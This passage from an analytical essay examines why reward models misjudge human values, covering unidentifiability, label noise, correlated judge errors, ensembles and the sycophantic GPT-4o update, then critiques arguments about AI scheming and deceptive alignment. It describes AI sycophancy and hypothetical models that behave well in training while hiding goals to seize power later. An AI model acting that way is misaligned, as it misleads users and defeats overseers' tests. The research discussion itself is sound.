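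A team learns more from an improvement. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that if a data source leaves the hypotheses exactly unidentifiable, more data from it never reduces the expected uncertainty about which hypothesis governs a disputed verdict. A statistically significant fall in that uncertainty therefore rules out exact unidentifiability. In simulations, Young's test for such a fall detected one in all ten runs on an identifiable problem and in none of the ten runs on an unidentifiable problem. But the test requires a complete list of the possible hypotheses and their prior probabilities, which nobody has for a real reward model.

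### Asking people again

Having the same people label the same pairs again separates random error from settled disagreement, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split. People will sometimes contradict their own earlier labels if the cause is random error, but only one another if it is settled disagreement. The other problems need not show up in relabelling, because labels can be stable and unanimous and still fit several hypotheses.

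Relabelling can't detect an error that everyone tends to make. The reviewers in an earlier example wanted accuracy, but chose the confident answer over the accurate one 60% of the time when they had to pick between them. If they labelled those pairs twice, they would contradict themselves on 48% of them, which looks like ordinary carelessness. If the company then took the majority of 25 independent labels for each pair, it would record the confident answer about 85% of the time, making the labels more consistent but less accurate.

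Companies increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and these judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the verdicts of ten such judges with reference labels. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then *n* judges carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

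The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could not raise the figure above five. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, the difference was significant under a test that treated every vote as independent but not under one that allowed for shared errors.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker judges increased the independent information but didn't always improve the verdicts. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and had a majority-vote accuracy of 91.5%, while the three frontier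 models alone were equivalent to 1.4 and reached 93.3%.

These results are about models, and people's errors may be less correlated. Either way, Hossain and colleagues could measure shared errors only because they had reference labels. A team therefore needs some answers that it trusts for reasons other than agreement.

### Another kind of evidence

If the values are unidentifiable from one source, a different source may identify them quickly. In the running example, the company could show reviewers a verified answer before they choose. If the reviewers switch to the accurate response, they wanted accuracy and had been using confidence as a sign of it, but if they still choose the confident response, they probably prefer confidence.

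However, verified answers also keep reviewers from making ordinary mistakes, so better results with them don't prove that the old source had left the values unidentifiable. The case for unidentifiability is stronger if much more data from the old source didn't help but a little from the new one did. Reviewers may also guess from the verified answer that the company wants them to reward accuracy. The new source may also be ambiguous, as Skalse and colleagues found for most of the sources they studied.

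### Why unidentifiability fits neither kind of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, and a team might hope that this division would tell it which data to buy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if one knew, such as a tired reviewer's slips. If J is the unknown hypothesis, D the data and Y the next label, the standard measure is

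H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

H(Y | D) is the total uncertainty about the label. H(Y | J, D) is the aleatoric part, and I(J; Y | D) is the epistemic part, the amount by which learning J would reduce the total.

The standard definition also requires that more data would remove epistemic uncertainty. Transient underdetermination meets this requirement, and random label noise fits the aleatoric category well enough, but unidentifiability fits neither category. Young shows this with an example in which a hidden coin determines the label of every input in region B. All the training data come from region A, where labels are random and independent of the coin. The standard measure counts all the uncertainty about region B as epistemic, because anyone who knew how the coin landed would have no doubt about the labels there. But no amount of data from region A reduces that uncertainty, so by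 the standard definition it isn't epistemic.

A single label from region B would reveal how the coin landed. Even if 10% of the labels there were wrong, ten labels would leave at most about 2% of the uncertainty on average. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would reduce, which includes unidentifiability.

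Conflicting labels are also hard to place in this division. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what counts as irreducible noise depends on the model, since a richer model may find structure in it. A 60/40 split between two groups of labellers is indistinguishable from chance for a reward model given only the answers, but becomes predictable if the model is also given each labeller's group.

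Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a team has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses that give opposite verdicts. According to *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined by how much the hypotheses disagree, and close to its minimum if defined by how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contains contradictions and needs replacing. For value learning, Young's amendment seems to be enough, because it separates advice to collect more data from advice to collect different data.

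### Searching for discriminating cases

Random samples may contain few cases on which rival hypotheses differ, but developers can search for such cases directly. For example, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

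Earlier work with this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

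People's judgments of the cases that a search turns up help to identify the problem. If their verdict is clear, checking whether the original source ever supplies such cases separates transient underdetermination (it does) from unidentifiability (it doesn't). If the data already contain many such cases and the model still gets them wrong, the labels or the learner are more likely to be at fault. People may well disagree about love and freedom, and then there is no single right answer for the reward model to have missed.

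The search can mislead whether or not it finds something. One-word answers are unlike most of what reward models see in training, so a strange score may only reflect a model's inability to handle unfamiliar inputs. A search that finds nothing rules out only the rivals it could have found. Comparing two reward models can't reveal a mistake that they share, and the regret-based methods in the maze experiments could find only the discriminating levels that their edits could reach.

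### Retraining with other seeds or other pretraining

If several hypotheses fit the data equally well, training again with a different random seed may produce a different one. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues show how to run this test. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, which gave them 25 reward models per task at each size.

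The 25 models were almost indistinguishable on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on a forum-post summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models diverged when the researchers used them to choose outputs or train a model to produce them. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models also gave another model's picks much lower scores when the two had different pretraining seeds than when they shared one.

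The researchers then fine-tuned a language model against one of the reward models. During training, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the language model's outputs, especially when the penalty for departing from its starting point was weak. The preference data hadn't fully determined the scores of those outputs, which depended partly on the pretraining seed. The system therefore had two problems, because optimisation had caused a distribution shift that exposed underdetermination. The experiment doesn't show whether more preference data would have removed the disagreement.

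Reward models can also differ harmlessly by an additive constant, which comparisons don't determine. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models in a way that keeps this constant near zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested ten reward models that shared a Gemma-2B base and found that constants alone could not explain the variation in their scores.

On newer models, the closest equivalent to the pretraining half of the test is by Christian and colleagues. They trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and found a difference in values that they describe as surprisingly durable. They also found it in the pretrained models, before any preference training. Their comparison is less controlled than the one with T5, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than a seed. Like midtraining on chosen documents, it shows that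 earlier training can influence which values a model learns from the same later data.

Before attributing differences between trained models to the random seed, a team needs to know how much results vary when the same model is tested again. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, tested the same trained models twice under the same conditions. For one type of policy, results varied 3.0 times as much between trained models as independent chance would produce, and 2.2 times as much between repeat tests of the same model. Much of the apparent effect of the seed could therefore have come from the testing.

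Results from too few seeds can also mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. Under one objective, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the direction of the effect in a single run would have depended on the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives.

### When an ensemble agrees on a mistake

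If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five models. On the summarising task, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds.

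Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After fine-tuning against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers contained lists. Summaries became twice as long on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning led to outputs on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

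*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reported a more hopeful result in a simple grid environment. Individual reward networks gave spuriously high scores to situations outside their training data, and averaging an ensemble of five eliminated the resulting failures. Averaging works well there because the networks overrate different situations, but it can't remove an error that they all share.

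Young shows that the amount of disagreement is unreliable too. In one experiment, eight small networks learnt to predict labels in the coin example. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because they all converged on the same 50% prediction, but the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. In a simple linear case where many solutions fit the data, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance between networks, even though the data are the same.

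A team can attribute disagreement between runs to underdetermination only after ruling out measurement noise and unfinished training. Runs can also agree on the wrong hypothesis, since they may share an inductive bias, a bias in the labels or a gap in the data.

### Comparing errors on familiar and new inputs

Label noise and conflicting labels cause errors on both familiar and new inputs. With distribution shift, performance should be good on familiar inputs and worse on new ones. Underdetermination can produce the same pattern, so a team also needs to check whether the errors consistently favour one kind of answer. For example, if medical questions are new to a reward model that has learnt to reward confidence, it will repeatedly pick the confident answer, whereas a model that can no longer score answers accurately will make errors that fit no rival hypothesis about what it learnt to reward.

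Low agreement with held-out labels may come from errors in those labels. If 20% of the test labels are randomly flipped, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 80% of them. High agreement can be just as misleading, because test labels from the same reviewers contain the same biases as the training labels. A model may also do worse on new inputs because they are harder to judge. A team can check this by training a second model on labels for the new inputs. If that model does badly too, distribution shift is probably not the main cause.

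The table gives what each problem predicts when it occurs alone.

| Test | Transient underdetermination | Unidentifiability | Label noise or conflict | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | The failure disappears, perhaps late | No improvement | Random errors average out; shared biases and conflicts remain | No improvement unless the data cover the new inputs |
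| Asking the same and different people again | Labels can be stable and unanimous | Labels can be stable and unanimous | People contradict themselves (random error) or hold steady but differ (conflict) | Labels can be stable on the old inputs |
| Another kind of evidence | Helps, but more of the old kind would too | Helps where the old kind could not | Trusted answers expose errors; conflicts remain | Helps if it covers the new inputs |
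| Searching for discriminating cases | The source supplies them, but rarely | The source never supplies them | The data contain them, with unreliable or opposed labels | They may be common in use and rare in training |
| Other seeds or pretraining | Runs may differ on discriminating cases | Runs may differ on discriminating cases | With ample data, runs tend to learn the same errors or compromise | Runs agree on familiar inputs and may differ on new ones |
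| Familiar and new inputs | Errors only where the hypotheses differ | Errors only where the hypotheses differ | Errors on familiar inputs too | Errors mainly on new inputs |

### Sycophancy: what the preference data contain

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is a disposition of the model (value learning in the second sense), but many explanations trace it to the human judgements used to train the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

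Random rater error can't explain this on its own, because it would favour disagreement as often as agreement. But in Wu's experiment, randomly flipping labels made reward models rely more on the length of an answer, and it might also strengthen an existing bias towards agreement.

A systematic bias is more plausible, but agreeing with users who are right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted examples by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, and its yes-or-no judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human ones in about 92% of test cases. The table shows how many percentage points more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

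| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, people strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people from five countries to study diverse values, raters slightly favoured correction. So people don't always prefer agreement. But the datasets differ in their raters, instructions, prompts and answers, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Having the same people label the same pairs under both sets of instructions would help test whether the instructions contributed.

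The type of agreement matters too. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. People may therefore prefer a kind answer without wanting a false one.

Another possible explanation is missing evidence. If most users' claims are valid, the rules "agree with users" and "agree only with users who are right" lead to the same choice on most pairs. Only invalid claims distinguish the two rules, and a dataset may contain few of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that such data could teach a broad association between agreement and reward. They audited the labels but didn't train reward models on them, so they don't show that this happens.

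Sycophancy can increase even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average than agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that fine-tuning makes agreement with a false claim in a given prompt more common exactly when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Here r is an answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

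Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time. Every correction scores 1 point. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest, which are especially charming, score 3, so agreeing answers average 0.3 points. With λ = 2, fine-tuning reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. With λ = 0.5, it raises agreement to 85% because the charming answers become much more common, and an audit of average preferences would not detect this.

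Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to elicit agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The increase could be due to distribution shift, if the models rarely saw such profiles in training, or the models may have learnt to use information about users to please them. Telling which explanation is right would require the companies' training data.

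### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

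This account makes systematic bias a more likely explanation than random error. OpenAI says user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and averaging many ratings would cancel out careless clicks but not that tendency. However, the ratings were only one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Missing evidence is another possible diagnosis. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may click thumbs-up as often for pleasant bad advice as for good advice. If so, no number of immediate ratings can distinguish the two, but asking the same users a month later might.

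OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also mentions conflicting values, arguing that no single default can suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Some users surely do want a warmer assistant than others, but that is a weak explanation for this failure. OpenAI's model spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had decided how the model should behave but failed to train it to behave that way.

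The evidence on whether new inputs caused the sycophancy is mixed. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But it had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Those users presumably asked the same sorts of questions as everyone else, so unfamiliar questions alone can't explain why the trial didn't reveal the problem. A likelier reason is that the trial measured approval, which was also part of the training signal. Some expert testers did feel that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

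The best-supported explanation is that user ratings systematically favored agreeable answers, and a change in the mix of rewards gave that preference more influence. How much this contributed is unknown, because OpenAI's account includes no results from retraining the model without the user ratings, with the original reward weights, or with other seeds. It also omits how often users approved of answers they later regretted, which we would need to know to distinguish a bias in the ratings from a limit on what ratings can reveal.

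## Arguments about learned values that confuse the four problems

Establishing why one update made GPT-4o sycophantic is hard, so claims about whether anyone can ever align an AI system need at least as much care. Several well-known arguments reach their conclusions about this by confusing one of the four problems with another, or by treating a possible failure as a probable one. Many people who make these arguments have a more careful version in mind, and some of those versions are sound.

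### Infinitely many rules fit the data

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article in Scientific American by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, summarises his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He argues that nobody can reliably align the values that a language model acquires (value learning in the second sense) with human ones. In his example, a model might learn either to tell humans the truth or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the data from before that date, and so do infinitely many similar rules. Arvan infers that no test can show which rule a model has learnt. In the paper he goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

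The paper draws on two philosophical puzzles. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things examined before a certain time and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't favour predicting that later emeralds will be green rather than blue. Saul Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has only added numbers below 57. That person's answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

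Arvan is right that if a rule changes the model's behaviour only once the model has power, behaviour in earlier tests cannot identify which rule the model follows, because no such test contains a case that would distinguish it from other rules. The date in his example has passed without any AI gaining power over humanity, so that rule will never produce a lie. But anyone can write another rule with a later date or no date.

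The mistake is to infer that the model probably learnt a rule because the rule fits the data. Infinitely many rivals can have any total probability, including a small one. Suppose someone gives the honest rule a probability of 99%, a rule that switches to lying next year 0.5%, one that switches the year after 0.25%, and so on, halving each time. Together, the rivals have a probability of 1%. Someone else could give the honest rule 1% and the rivals 99%. If every rule fits the data equally well, neither the data nor the number of rules supports one assignment over the other. The probabilities depend on which rules training tends to produce, which is its inductive bias.

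A common objection is that Arvan's reasoning would rule out all induction. Gravity has worked every year so far, but that record also fits infinitely many theories on which it stops next year or the year after. The forum question *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* raises this comparison and replies that although simple explanations tend to be right about nature, no one can safely assume the same about language models, because their learning algorithms may have complex, unintended consequences.

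This reply is half right, since a network's inductive bias need not match people's sense of what is simple, and the experiments with Llama and Gemma showed that two networks can differ from each other too. But training is also a natural process that researchers can study by retraining a network many times, varying its data, and counting how often a hidden switch appears. They can't run that experiment with power over humanity as the trigger, so they must extrapolate from other triggers. That extrapolation may be unreliable, but showing that requires evidence about how networks generalise, which a list of rival rules doesn't provide.

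Arvan's own recommendation faces the same difficulty. He thinks adequate behaviour is possible only through the means societies use with people, such as police and social practices that deter misconduct. But "obeys when threatened with punishment" and "obeys when threatened with punishment until next March" fit the same record of behaviour. If infinitely many rival hypotheses made safety tests worthless, they would make the evidence for deterrence worthless too.

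A trained network also differs from an unknown law of nature because its developers have its parameters, which completely specify the function it computes. It is still difficult to work out what that function does on inputs nobody has tried. Arvan replies that language models are so complex that researchers have to interpret them largely by observing them. This fairly describes current practice, but it is a practical limit and doesn't follow from underdetermination.

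A commenter on the forum question describes a case in which engineers overcame such a limit. In 1994, Intel spent $475 million replacing Pentium chips that made mistakes in division. Nobody can test a divider on every pair of numbers, because standard double-precision numbers give about 2 × 10^31 combinations of significant digits, and checking a billion per second would take more than 600 trillion years. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves properties of a design mathematically, and according to the commenter it has since avoided another major recall for that kind of error. An infinite or astronomical number of untested cases therefore doesn't by itself make assurance impossible. The example is less reassuring about values, because Intel could state exactly what correct division is.

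Arvan also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the number of rules. If a system had misaligned goals and understood its situation, hiding those goals would often be its best strategy. It would not need a separate rule for each date, since the decision to behave well now and differently later would follow from its goals and its reasoning. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good values. The argument holds, but only as a conditional, so concluding that systems probably are misaligned also requires evidence that training tends to produce such goals.

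### Most goals that fit are bad

Counting arguments are meant to supply that missing probability. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets one out in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A very wide range of goals could motivate such a plan, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

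Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can give almost any output on other inputs. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise. They illustrate this with a network that learnt to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function drawn at random from all those that fit the examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right, yet trained networks generalise to new sums.

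Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. By rewarding a network for failing on unseen data, the researchers found versions with nearly perfect training accuracy that scored less than 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, although the bad versions were often close to it in their parameters. Ordinary training therefore isn't equally likely to produce every network that fits the training data.

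Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour some. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show what is wrong with this rule. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone describes the process. Likewise, spreading probability evenly over goals gives a different answer from spreading it evenly over a network's parameters.

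According to Belrose and Pope, such problems have convinced most philosophers that the principle is false. Novack defends a more careful version in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*: if one has no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, one ought not to believe either more than the other. Even if Novack is right, the principle has little force here, because what researchers know about training gives them reason to expect some networks more than others.

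Carlsmith accepts much of this but denies that it refutes his view. He calls the version above the strict counting argument and gives more weight to a "hazy" one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them all. He admits that this argument isn't especially principled.

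Carlsmith replies to the parody with the example of Bob, who ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we can reasonably think it quite likely that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but it's unclear why that should much change our view of where he ate. Similarly, he thinks the fact that networks don't overfit is little evidence about scheming unless someone identifies what training favours and shows that schemers lack it. A schemer does generalise in one clear sense, since it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

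Belrose and Pope suggest that training favours functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith calls such evidence more interesting than the philosophy of indifference, and he seems right. If the evidence is good, the counting argument becomes irrelevant. But the evidence is indirect, since researchers have observed such biases on ordinary tasks, and a capable system that reasons about its situation might produce a sharp change in behaviour from a simple goal.

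Other defenders say that the parody attacks a count nobody serious uses, in which all possible functions count equally. They weight each kind of model by how many bits it would take to specify. Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of well-behaved model to religious figures. A model like Christ has the goal that its developers want. One like Martin Luther follows a description of the goal, as Luther followed the Bible. One like Blaise Pascal wants something else and behaves well to avoid punishment. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, more Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

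Weighting goals by simplicity changes how much the number of bad goals matters. If a million bad goals and one good goal are all equally likely, the odds of a bad one are a million to one. If the good goal is 30 bits simpler than each of the others, and each bit halves the probability, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. If it is 10 bits more complex, they are about a billion to one against it. An advantage of about 20 bits is enough to offset a million rivals, so the argument depends on how many bits each goal takes in a real network, which nobody has measured. Belrose and Pope add that Hubinger's comparison makes sense only if the individual members of each kind are about equally likely, which again assumes indifference.

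Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks the same intuition lies behind the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI. Gyges quotes statements that the space of possible minds is enormous, and a claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". He compares them to the creationist argument that functioning proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance. Evolution doesn't draw proteins at random, and developers don't draw minds at random either, since they start from human data and earlier systems. Gyges anticipates the reply that the size of the space only shows that dangerous minds are possible, and says people retreat to this weaker claim when someone challenges the stronger one. The weaker claim is true, but it can't support near-certainty of disaster.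 *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a different objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that defends MIRI's position. It argues that the book relies on parables and presents no theory that data could refute.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* defends the counting argument more carefully. The commenter says that there may be no single correct way to describe the space of goals, but that under almost any description friendly goals will be a tiny part of it unless someone builds in very specific information. The post's author replies that only a tiny fraction of the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. It is unknown whether training can favour friendliness as easily. By the end of the exchange, both think that counting provides some evidence and that the main task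 is to understand how training changes the odds.

The strict counting argument fails, and the hazy one is a reason not to dismiss scheming but doesn't show how likely scheming is. A better argument doesn't rely on counting. According to the forum post *Returning to ARC*, developers may end up with models that scheme or that seek reward for its own sake, and training on behaviour alone can't penalise either. The outcome then depends on how models generalise, which developers have only crude tools for controlling. The post guesses that there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

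This version starts from unidentifiability and adds our ignorance about inductive bias, which is enough to justify concern. To do more than guess, we would need experiments in which good and bad goals earn exactly the same reward. These would have to be repeated across many pretrained models, with a later test to show which goal each system acquired. Brown and Young ran such experiments with coloured shapes in mazes. Experiments on scheming would also need systems that understand they are in training, so results from small models may not carry over.

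### Large datasets and strange inputs

In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, two people used the word "unidentifiability" for different problems. The exchange followed Wheaton's post *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, in which he argues that models are very unlikely to behave well in training only to protect goals of their own. For that to happen, he says, a model's behaviour must depend on long-term goals, and the model must understand both what its developers want and that it is in training.

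A commenter asked why Wheaton believed that large datasets would prevent unidentifiability. Stated without qualification, this belief treats unidentifiability as a problem that more data will solve, when in fact it persists however large the dataset is.

Wheaton's actual claim is more defensible. He thinks internet text contains enough information to pin down the idea of following directions subject to ethical considerations. This claim is about the variety of the text as much as its size. Web text includes arguments, corrections, dilemmas and complaints about people who followed the letter of an instruction, so it may contain cases that distinguish this idea from similar ones and that a set of demonstrations lacks. The definition both were using, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, also made confusion likely. Under that definition, a concept is unidentifiable when a dataset doesn't contain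 enough information to pinpoint it, which can happen because the sample is too small or because the source could never provide enough.

Even so, web text may settle what "ethical" means but not whether later training makes a model act ethically or only appear to. Wheaton expects a model to understand what its developers want before reinforcement learning gives it long-term goals, so training would direct it towards the goal it already understands. Researchers could test this by examining models at intervals during training to see whether understanding comes first and whether models that understand the goal earlier are more likely to adopt it. Without such evidence, his argument supports optimism but not a probability below 1%.

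The commenter replied with an example from GPT-2, an early language model trained on roughly eight million web pages. In the SolidGoldMagikarp work, researchers searched for the inputs that would make the model assign the highest probability to a particular next word. For words such as "girl", "USA" and "evil", these inputs were nonsense. The commenter thought this was what one would expect if unidentifiability were a major problem, because the model seemed to understand these words very differently from people.

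Wheaton replied that odd outputs on carefully designed gibberish look more like a failure of capability than a wrong goal. Such outputs have several possible explanations. The model may have seen too little text of that kind, in which case more would help. It may have no usable grasp of such inputs at all. Or it may have a definite but alien concept that agrees with the human one on all ordinary text. Only the last could show unidentifiability, and even then someone would have to show that no more web text would separate the two concepts. A search for extreme inputs will also find a model's rarest errors, just as optimisation against a reward model does.

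The commenter accepted that the point had little to do with deceptive alignment, but still expected that whatever an AI treated as maximally ethical would be about as strange as those inputs. There is a sound argument here about distribution shift. A system that strongly optimises a learnt concept will search for such extremes, so the concept's success on ordinary cases doesn't help much. Retraining GPT-2 with more data or other seeds would help identify the cause, though it wouldn't show what a much larger model does today.

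### An unidentified reward and an unsafe result

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* argues that behaviour is a very imprecise way to specify goals. Many features of a goal don't affect the behaviour that developers can observe and reward, so AI systems trained this way "will, by default, pursue unintended goals". People often make a similar argument about inferring human values (the first sense). They argue that many reward functions fit what people do, so a machine that learns one of them will be unsafe.

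The first premise is correct in both cases, but as the walker example showed, a reward function can be unidentifiable in ways that never affect what a system does. If a team is certain of the right policy for every situation its system will face, it doesn't need to be certain of the reward function.

Whether an ambiguity is harmful can depend on what the learned values are used for. Suppose Carla thinks it equally likely that only people alive today matter and that only future people do, while Dan is sure that both matter equally. A project that gives 10 points to people today and nothing to future people is worth 5 to each of them, on average, and one that gives 4 points to both groups is worth 4. Both choose the first, so a machine that only has to choose as they would can treat them alike. But if the machine had established that only future people matter, it should recommend the second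 project to Carla, who would want to know, while the first would still be better by Dan's values. Watching them might eventually reveal the difference, because Carla has a reason to read moral philosophy and Dan doesn't. If neither can learn anything more, their choices will remain identical.

A learner can also act safely while several reward functions remain possible. Suppose one action is worth 10 points under the first reward function and −100 under the second, while another is worth 6 under both. A learner that gives the two functions equal weight will take the second action without knowing which function is right. The danger arises when the learner settles on one function and ignores the rest, or when every available action is terrible under some function that still fits the data.

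Repairing the argument requires naming two reward functions that fit the data, a situation the system will meet in which they imply different actions, and a reason to think it will act on the worse function. *Without fundamental advances* partly does this by arguing that doing novel science requires an AI to learn new facts and skills, so its capabilities will change over time and bring dangerous distribution shifts. That makes it plausible that hidden differences between goals will start to matter, but it doesn't yet justify "by default", which is again a claim about which goals training favours.

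### Inconsistent people

Another argument is that if people's values are inconsistent, a machine has nothing to learn in the first sense. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant said this inconsistency was a good reason to think the search for "the true human utility function" was doomed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the same assumption more broadly, and points out that inverse reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO all assume that a reward or utility function models people's preferences well.

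These are strong objections to using a single utility function. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome. No assignment of scores can represent this, because Rome's score would have to be higher than itself. But suppose the person is choosing among ten cities, consistently prefers these three to the other seven, and ranks those seven without a cycle. Of the 45 comparisons, the 42 outside the cycle fit an ordinary ranking. A travel agent could learn a great deal from those 42 and would know to book Rome, Paris or Lisbon.

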